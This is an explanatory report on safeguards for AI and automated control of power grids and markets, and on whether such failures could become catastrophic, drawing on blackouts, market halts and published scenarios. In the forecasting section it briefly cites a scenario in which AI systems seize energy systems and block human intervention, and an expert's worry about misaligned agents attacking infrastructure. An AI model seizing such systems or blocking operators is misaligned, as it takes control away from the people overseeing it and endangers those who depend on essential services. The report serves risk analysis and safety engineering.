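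Training can reduce how often a controller violates its limits. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that its controller cut voltage violation ratios from between 0.015 and 0.043 to below 0.005 in simulation. But when a limit changes, engineers can update a separate filter directly, while a network that learned the old limit may need retraining.

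### Safety checks that share the controller's data

A safety check that relies on the same data as the controller can make the same mistake. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a check that runs each command from an AI agent on a computer model of the grid before releasing it. A random program stood in for the agent and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format alone released all 421, while the check using the grid model released none.

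That perfect score shows only that the software followed its own rules, because the grid model it used to check commands was also used to classify them as unsafe. Rafy then made the true line limits lower than those in the model. The check accepted 10% of unsafe commands when the true limits were 5% lower, and 30% when they were 20% lower.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied requests to let solar units on a simulated local grid export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The grid had three phases, each with its own voltage. In one test, the utility's records misstated which phase a solar unit was on, so the computer model predicted the voltage rise on the wrong phase. A conventional check approved 42% of the unsafe requests.

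Xia added two checks. The first adds the predicted voltage rise to new readings from smart meters, which the original estimate did not use, and compares the total with the limit. This reduced unsafe approvals to 28%. The second carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. Together, the two checks reduced unsafe approvals to 12%.

Widening the safety margin by lowering the permitted voltage half a percentage point cut unsafe approvals to 13% in the same test, nearly matching Xia's combined check. However, it rejected 51% of safe requests when the records were correct, compared with 22% for the combined check. Both rejection rates would be lower in ordinary use, because Xia chose requests close to the limit.

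The check is also less reliable after a smaller trial. Xia let two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, use the combined check as a tool. With phase errors in the records, 44 of the 135 settings that passed after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. A small trial causes a small change, which meter noise can hide. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, since the system chose the smaller trial when there was less room for error. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, because the agents nearly always used it anyway and the remaining violations came almost entirely from the check's own mistakes.

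### Expiry times and version checks

A command can carry an expiry time, after which the equipment ignores it, so that a delayed plan cannot take effect after conditions have changed. If a plan relies on 60 MW of spare capacity on a neighbouring line, and the flow on that line rises by at most 3 MW a minute, the spare capacity could be used up in 20 minutes. The plan should expire within that time, so that a switch that receives the command two hours late does nothing.

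A version check detects whether another program has changed the settings since the system read them. For example, a command might apply only if the settings are still version 41. The database must compare the versions and write the new settings in one indivisible step. Otherwise, another program can change the settings between the check and the write, which is how an old plan replaced a newer one in Amazon's 2025 outage.

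Approvals need the same protection. In the version of Xia's experiment where the check was compulsory, the grid accepted an approval only for the exact settings that had been checked, so an agent could not get approval for one change and then make another.

Expiry times can create a common-cause failure. Suppose 300 batteries supply 5 MW each, under commands that last ten minutes. If the program that issues the commands crashes, the grid could lose 1,500 MW as the commands expire. Giving the commands different lifetimes spreads out the loss, and each battery also needs a rule for what to do without instructions. With version checks, a slow program on a busy system may never finish, because the settings may have changed every time it tries to write.

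### Rate limits and staged release

A rate limit caps how much or how often software may change something. It gives people and other controllers more time to respond to a wrong action, but does not correct the action itself. In RAND's simulated market, restricting every player to small changes prevented the worst outcome but left the market inefficient.

A limit on how fast an automatic system may change power output can delay its response to an emergency. A limit of 50 MW a minute might suit a normal day, but after a 500 MW power station fails, it would take ten minutes to replace the lost power. Engineers could allow faster changes when independent meters confirm an emergency. They also need a limit on the combined change, because 200 controllers that each stay within 5 MW a minute can together change output by 1,000 MW a minute.

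A staged release installs a change on a few machines first and extends it to the rest only if those machines keep working. Suppose a faulty update crashes each machine about once in 1,000 hours. A trial on ten machines for one hour would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. A trial on 500 machines for a day would cause about 12 crashes, enough for engineers to notice.

A longer trial doesn't help if the fault appears only under unusual conditions, as with Microsoft's defective update in 2026. Other faults appear only when nearly everyone has adopted the change. If a model makes all the batteries using it sell at the same moment, the price barely moves when 1% of the batteries on a grid use it, but may collapse when they all do. A successful small trial is therefore not evidence that full adoption is safe, though engineers can simulate full adoption.

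Staged release also keeps the old version in use for longer. If each of Cloudflare's lists of bot traits took an hour to reach every machine, the last machines to receive it would always be using information at least an hour old.

### Narrow permissions and off switches

Permissions limit which commands an agent can issue. In Rafy's design, the agent has no credentials for the equipment and can propose only four kinds of action: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand or do nothing. It cannot delete a database, but it can still propose opening the wrong line. Permissions are therefore most useful for blocking actions that the agent's task never requires, especially irreversible ones, which Nagaraj and Lee recommend preventing.

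Narrow permissions may prevent an agent or engineer from making repairs in an emergency. Staff may then grant broad permissions and forget to withdraw them. Permissions that expire after an hour would reduce this risk.

Some designs instead reverse actions that turn out badly. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tries a plan in a simulated copy of the grid and undoes it if the grid has not improved. On a real grid, however, demand may have changed since the action, so returning a switch to its old position could overload a different line.

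An off switch stops software that has already begun to act, so it must not depend on the network or login service that the software might bring down. Its designers also have to decide what happens once the software stops. If operators switch off automatic generation control, governors still respond to changes in frequency, but someone must correct the remaining error by hand. A trading firm that stops sending new orders must also cancel those waiting at the exchange, and it still owns what it has already bought.

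### Spare capacity for any single loss

Grid operators usually plan for the loss of any single major component, a rule known as N−1. If three lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, supply a city, the operator keeps the total at or below 1,000 MW so that any two lines can carry it. This leaves at least a third of the capacity unused, but the city keeps its supply if one line fails, whether from a storm or a wrong command.

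The N−1 rule requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any one component, but it does not cover two losses at once. If three lines together carry 1,000 MW, a shared model that disconnected two of them would leave the third carrying all 1,000 MW, twice its limit. Operators can also use up their spare capacity without noticing if the limits in their records are too high or demand grows faster than forecast.

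Before it acts, a learned controller can check whether the grid would withstand the loss of a single line. The controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates each of its ten most promising actions with different single lines out of service, then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loading. The check leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascading failure.

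If all ten actions would leave the grid vulnerable to some line failure, the controller drops the check and chooses the action that works best with every line intact. This lets it still act, but removes the protection when the grid is most fragile. A real controller would at least need to warn the operators that it had dropped the check.

### Order limits and trading halts

In US securities markets, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. The SEC published the final rule in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), six months after the flash crash. Brokers must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The rule's text on GovInfo also requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so customers cannot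 loosen them. SEC staff say the rule aims to protect the broker, other market participants and the financial system.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute on average, so if a working limit had stopped the router after two minutes, the loss might have been closer to $20 million, assuming it built up evenly.

A poorly designed limit can trap a firm in a bad position. If it counts purchases and sales in the same way, a firm that has bought too much may be unable to sell. The rule also gives little protection against crowding, because each broker checks only the orders that pass through it. A hundred firms could each sell $50 million of shares within their limits and together sell $5 billion.

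Trading halts apply to the whole market. In the United States, during most of the day, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. A halt can interrupt a chain of automatic selling, but it also prevents people who need cash from getting it, which can lead them to sell before the halt begins.

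### China's halts of January 2016

China introduced a similar system on 4 January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A move of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index fell past both limits on the first day.

On 7 January it happened again, much faster. The index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed from the pause. Investors could trade for less than 15 minutes in total that day. Regulators suspended the system from 8 January.

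The halts gave investors a reason to sell quickly. Someone who needs cash by the afternoon may wait while shares are down 6%, but not if a fall of another percentage point will close the market. When many investors sell for this reason, they cause the closure they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect. It was probably stronger because the two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two US limits.

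The halts did not cause the whole decline. Investors were already worried about weak economic data and a falling currency, and share prices fell further later in January, after the halts had ended. The case suggests that the prospect of a halt can speed up selling when prices are close to the limit. AI traders that predict the halt could make this worse by selling within seconds of one another.

### When every device takes the safe option at once

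Disconnecting is usually a safe response for a single device, because it protects the device and has little effect on the grid. It becomes dangerous when thousands of devices do it together, as in the Iberian blackout, where each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

Fallbacks for AI systems could cause a shortage if many of them trigger at once. Suppose 40 utilities use the same forecasting model, and each has a drift alarm that switches it to a more cautious method, which requires buying an extra 100 MW of reserve. If one utility switches, it pays a little more than usual. If a sudden change in demand sets off all 40 alarms, the utilities try to buy 4,000 MW at once, and the market may not have that much to sell.

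One remedy is to give devices different thresholds and delays. This helps if the first few responses relieve the problem enough to make the rest unnecessary. In Spain the first responses made the problem worse, so staggering them would probably have slowed the cascade without stopping it.

During a grid disturbance, equipment should by default stay connected and counteract the disturbance, for instance by absorbing reactive power when voltage is high. It must still disconnect before it is damaged, so owners and grid operators have to agree on how much disturbance it should tolerate. Devices that disconnect should reconnect at different times, because reconnecting all at once can cause a second disturbance.

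### Keeping a fallback ready

A fallback needs a data source that the main controller's failure will not affect. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server took over the main server's stalled alarm program and soon failed too. Separate sensors and a separate communication link would prevent some failures of this kind, though they add cost and can also develop faults.

The data behind a fallback rule must also be current. A rule that schedules 30 gigawatts of generation for every winter evening may have been adequate when engineers wrote it, but not after several data centres have joined the grid. Engineers can detect an outdated rule by calculating its output while the main controller runs the grid, then comparing that output with what the grid needed.

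Regular use reveals faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. Suppose a fallback has a 1% chance each month of developing a hidden fault. If engineers test it once a year and repair what they find, the fallback will be broken about 6% of the time on average. If they test it monthly, the figure falls to about 0.5%.

Tests of the fallback should include real handovers, because running it in parallel does not show whether the switch works or whether the fallback can carry the full load. A handover can cause an outage, and engineers can reduce that risk by starting with a small part of the system at a quiet time. Eventually, they need to test a handover under heavy load.

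### Matching safeguards to failures

A safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing about another, or may make it worse.

| Safeguard | Incorrect model | Stale model | Cascade | Common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe envelope | Blocks unsafe actions if its own data and limits are right | Same, until its limits become outdated | Can prevent the first overload | Weak if it shares the controller's data |
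| Expiry and version checks | No direct help | Stop old commands, but not new commands from an old model | Stop late actions that would start one | Can cause one if commands expire together |
| Rate limits | Slow the damage | Give drift alarms time to work | Slow the spread, but may delay a rescue | Need a limit on the combined change |
| Staged release | Catches faults that appear early | Can keep an old model in use longer | Limits how many machines fail first | Strong against a faulty shared update |
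| Narrow permissions | Remove the most harmful actions | Remove the most harmful actions | Block some starting points | Limit what every copy can do |
| Spare capacity | Absorbs one wrong action | Absorbs moderate errors | Stops it after a single loss | Fails if several losses coincide |
| Pre-trade limits | Stop one firm's runaway orders | Stop one firm's runaway orders | Limit each firm's contribution | Weak when many firms sell within their limits |
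| Trading halts | Give firms time to find a fault | Give firms time to update their models | Interrupt selling, but may speed it up beforehand | Pause every firm, but leave the shared cause |
| Off switch and fallback | Stop further errors once someone notices | Same, if the fallback is current | Often too slow | Can cause one if everyone switches together |

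## Could such a failure be catastrophic?

Nearly all the failures described so far ended within hours or days. An outage of that length can cost billions of dollars and kill some people. In this section, a catastrophe means that tens of millions of people lose essential services for weeks and many thousands die.

The argument that AI acting without review could cause one has five premises:

1. Companies will let AI control large parts of grids, networks and markets without review.
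2. Conditions will at some point change in a way that leaves many models wrong but confident.
3. The errors will spread from one component to the next, or occur in many components at once.
4. The harm will grow faster than people or safeguards can correct it.
5. Recovery will be slow enough for mass harm.

All five premises must hold, so a catastrophe of this kind is no more likely than the least likely of them. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. If the first four were certain and slow recovery had a 1% chance, the chance of all five would be 1%.

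### Delegation, confident errors and spread

Utilities give AI little direct control today, and official guidance favours human approval, so wide delegation may never happen. But the potential savings give utilities a reason to delegate, and a forecast can end up controlling equipment simply because someone connects it to a scheduling program. In a RAND simulation of a very cold week in Europe, software that adjusts heating in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Larger reserves also let a grid absorb larger errors, which weakens the argument that a failure could be catastrophic.

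When a confident model is wrong, the error may still be small. During the French lockdown of 2020, an extreme disruption, the average error in electricity demand forecasts rose to only about 5%, which a well-supplied grid can cover. Errors could be larger in emergencies that are rare in the training data, and RAND warns that AI might make erratic decisions in such cases. An emergency also uses up reserves, so even a modest error can then do harm.

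AI might also stop failures from spreading by isolating a fault sooner than an operator could. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effects on the security of critical infrastructure, lists as an open research question when AI amplifies a failure and when it dampens one. However, a failure could be catastrophic even if AI is no worse than older automation. Fixed-rule equipment in Spain and Portugal disconnected in a cascade in 2025, and AI controllers that share a model could do the same.

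Engineers rely on automatic relays and governors, rather than people, to correct the fastest faults on a power grid. These devices act within seconds or less, whatever a learned controller does. But harm can happen faster than safeguards can correct it, even when they work. Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed and still raised the voltage further.

Relays disconnect equipment to keep it from burning out, so a grid can collapse within seconds and remain almost undamaged. Whether a collapse would be catastrophic depends mostly on how long recovery takes, and the speed of the collapse is a poor guide to that.

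### Restarting a dead grid

Past blackouts are the best evidence that recovery is usually quick. Spain and Portugal had power again in less than a day. Recovery from the 2003 blackout took longer. According to the final official report, some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can produce any. After a complete collapse, operators begin with a few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Engineers call this a black start. The first station energises a line to a larger station, which can then start too. Operators connect some customers at each stage, because generators need a load to run steadily.

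A mistake at any stage of restarting a grid can undo the work. When power returns after hours without it, refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all switch on together, so a district that normally draws 10 megawatts (MW) may draw 20. The extra 10 MW would barely affect a large grid, but in a small restarted area with only 60 MW of generation, it could lower the frequency until relays disconnect the generators, and the crew would have to begin again. Before joining two such areas, operators must match their frequency and voltage and line up their voltage waves, because joining them out of step can damage generators.

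Restoration normally speeds up as more stations come back. If crews start with 100 MW and double the supply every two hours, they reach 30,000 MW after about 16 hours. A second collapse at the eighth hour would set them back eight hours. The outage would last weeks only if something kept stopping the restart or left too little working equipment to supply everyone.

Backup power could run out before operators restart the grid. Substation switches, control links and telephones depend on batteries or diesel generators during a blackout. When those fail, crews have to drive to substations and operate switches by hand, with no easy way to coordinate. Operators who have rarely run a grid without automation would be slower still. A learned controller would probably not help much, because complete restarts are so rare that its training data may not contain one.

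### The Lloyd's scenario of a blackout lasting weeks

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's with the University of Cambridge, describes how a blackout might last for weeks. It models a deliberate attack, not a mistake by automatic software. Hackers put malware into power station control rooms in the north-eastern United States. They disable safety systems, then rapidly open and close circuit breakers so that 50 generators fall out of step with the grid and burn out. The blackout affects 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington DC. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and does not present it as a prediction.

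About half the area has power again within three days, but full recovery takes much longer. Lloyd's gives three versions.

| Version | Damaged generators | Time until 90% of power is back | Average time without power across the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days |
| Middle | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days |
| Most extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days |

The mildest and middle versions have the same number of damaged generators, but the average outage is more than twice as long in the middle version. The speed of reconnection can therefore matter as much as the amount of damage.

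Part of the delay comes from caution. Owners of undamaged power stations do not know what destroyed the others, and they would rather lose revenue by staying off than risk losing a generator, so parts of New York City go without power for up to two weeks.

Lloyd's estimates that the blackout in its scenario would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The official US-Canadian investigation estimated that the 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. The Lloyd's blackout affects less than twice as many people but costs at least 24 times as much. The estimates use different methods, but the longer outage in the Lloyd's scenario probably explains much of the gap.

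### Services that fail when power stays off

Many services have backup power for a short outage but not for a long one. In the Lloyd's scenario, they fail as follows.

| Service | At first | As the outage continues |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pumps lose power and drinking water becomes limited | Sewage spills contaminate the supply of 2 million people |
| Telephones | Calls overload the network; mobile service runs on backup power | Batteries fail and generators run out of fuel |
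| Fuel and transport | Traffic lights fail and drivers rush to buy fuel | Fewer fuel stations operate and most people stop driving |
| Payments | Electronic payments fail and shops accept only cash | Few cash machines work, so many people cannot get cash |
| Hospitals | Backup generators keep equipment running | Some generators fail, and treatment equipment stops |

These services also depend on one another. A hospital's generator needs diesel, but the fuel depot needs electricity to pump it and the hospital needs a telephone to order it. If a hospital stores enough fuel for three days, a 12-hour outage uses a sixth of it, but a three-week outage requires six more full deliveries, at a time when waterworks, telephone companies and care homes also need diesel.

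Financial cost is a poor measure of this danger. Lloyd's cites research estimating that ordinary power interruptions in the United States cost roughly $96 billion a year (range $36 billion to $156 billion). Interruptions of five minutes or less account for 67% of that. These short interruptions are expensive because they disrupt so many businesses, but few last long enough to threaten anyone's water or medical care.

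A power outage that lasts days can be deadly in dangerous weather. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, millions of people lost power, some for several days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from hypothermia. Frozen equipment and fuel shortages, not faulty control software, caused most of the power shortage. Operators deliberately cut off customers to prevent the whole grid from collapsing, which would have required restarting it from a complete shutdown in the same cold.

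### Why damaged equipment matters more

An operator can close an open switch in seconds once it is safe, but a burned-out transformer has to be replaced. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, which can take more than a year, and utilities keep few spares. A utility with ten suitable spares can replace ten failed transformers as soon as it can move and install them, but if forty fail, thirty sites may have to wait for new ones to be built.

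Even severe damage need not leave a whole region without power for weeks. Suppose a region needs 60 gigawatts (GW) at its summer peak and has power stations that can supply 66 GW. Stations that software wrongly switches off can restart, but if it destroys 9 GW of capacity, 57 GW remain, which is 95% of peak demand. Once the grid is running again, operators can rotate the cuts so that each district loses power for about one hour in twenty during the peak, while keeping hospitals and waterworks supplied. A shortage of transformers is harder to spread across districts, because a city may be unable to receive power even when nearby stations can generate enough.

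A faulty controller would have difficulty causing damage on this scale. In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers spend months looking for weaknesses, and protective relays still prevent the attack at 57% of the infected control rooms. A controller acting on a bad forecast would not be looking for ways around the relays. If it sent too much power through a line, a separate relay should disconnect the line before it is badly damaged.

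The defence is weaker if the same model sets the protective limits. For example, a model might estimate how hot a transformer gets so that a utility can load it more heavily. As a rule of thumb, transformer insulation ages twice as fast for every 6 °C increase in temperature. If the model underestimated the temperature by 18 °C, the insulation would age eight times as fast, and a transformer meant to last 40 years might last five. If many utilities used the model, a heatwave could destroy dozens of weakened transformers within days. An independent temperature sensor on each transformer would catch the error, provided the same model did not set its threshold.

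Fear of a repeat could also delay recovery after an AI failure. Unlike an attacker who may still be hiding in the system, a faulty model can be switched off, but operators first have to know that it caused the failure and where else it is running. Utilities without a complete list of their AI would take longer to find out, and a neural network's error may be hard to diagnose. Owners of undamaged plants might wait to restart, as they do in the Lloyd's scenario. A tested fallback would let them restart before anyone had explained the error.

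Slow recovery is the weakest premise in the argument because it requires widespread damage, repeated failed restarts or prolonged uncertainty about the cause, and most blackouts involve none of these for long. Even a catastrophe lasting weeks would be far from human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone claiming extinction would need to explain why people could not survive or restore the services.

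### Scenarios and forecasts

In a 2025 Bloomberg article, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield imagined a failure across cloud computing, power and finance. In his scenario, a minor bug disables a large internet provider in July 2028. Its customers' AI agents rent servers elsewhere, and agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for an attack and restrict access. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars stop and block ambulances. Investors' trading agents make the markets so erratic that authorities close them.

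Each agent in the story does roughly what its owner wanted, which illustrates how reasonable local actions can combine badly. The story assumes far more autonomy than utilities and financial firms report today. Even so, the fictional disaster ends after days, with hundreds of deaths and trillions of dollars in market losses, and does not include the weeks without water, fuel or medical care that would make it a catastrophe by the definition used here.

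Real precedents have the same limitation. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for accidental harm from interacting AI agents, but most prices recovered within an hour.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a much longer disruption, in which AI systems seize energy systems and block human intervention. It assumes that 5–15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. It values each megawatt-hour of lost supply at $10,000 to $15,000, so a city short of 1,000 MW would lose $10 million to $15 million an hour. The hazard is different when an authorised model acts on a wrong estimate, because operators could switch it off and begin repairs.

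In the best-known dated forecast, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026), the consultancy Gartner predicts such a shutdown by 2028. In one example, a badly configured model misclassifies demand as instability and needlessly disconnects whole regions. Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method. It also sets no minimum length for the shutdown, so an hour-long outage might fulfil the prediction without being a catastrophe.

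Gartner also states that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. Fixed-rule automatic generation control still does much of this balancing, so Gartner may overstate how much AI already controls. The company recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) notes that manual intervention and fail-safe design are long-standing principles of industrial safety. These safeguards are a reason to doubt that a misconfigured model would cause lasting damage, though an override would be too slow to stop a collapse that takes seconds.

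### How experts judge the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats unreliable AI as a malfunction. Its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report concludes that no combination of current methods eliminates failures. It also warns that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. These conclusions support the premises about wrong outputs and late correction, but they do not establish that essential services would stay down for weeks.

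Experts disagree about both the size of the danger and its source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who expects many narrow AI systems, such as those managing power grids, to cause numerous smaller harms within five years. Another considers catastrophe "quite likely" if current practice continues, because misaligned agents could carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. The second expert is worried about deliberate action by an AI system, so this view adds little support to the argument about mistaken models.

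The outages of November 2026 encouraged people who think ordinary engineering can contain the danger. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, said on public radio that the outages were temporary and had no material impact, though he considered more of them practically certain (WGCU, *What's going on with all the tech outages?*, 2026). "No material impact" is too generous, since Microsoft's outage led British hospitals to cancel operations, but the services did return quickly.

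Analysts at Forrester, a research company, reached a similar view. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* quotes them describing the outages as "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". They recommend mapping dependencies, simulating failures in the services a company relies on, and measuring how well it can reverse a change. These steps shorten outages whether or not AI caused them, but only if companies take them beforehand.

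Schneier's own concerns differ from those in the scenario on his website. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), he warns that AI will find and exploit loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and other systems of rules, even without malice. He blames the November outages on companies that cut redundancy to save money, according to TMZ's *Harvard Lecturer Bruce Schneier Says Recent Outages Aren't Cyberattacks* (2026). If he is right, the same pressure to save money could slow recovery, because spare transformers, larger batteries and extra repair crews earn nothing on a normal day but can determine whether an outage lasts hours or weeks.

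Nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe of this kind. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that the distributions of losses from AI-related failures in energy and transport are unknown, including how often extreme losses occur. Lloyd's roughly estimated the frequency of its attack scenario, placing it within the one-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. A one-in-200-year event has about a 5% chance of happening in ten years. Lloyd's estimate dates from 2015 and concerns skilled attackers who set out to destroy generators, so it cannot be applied to AI that makes a mistake.
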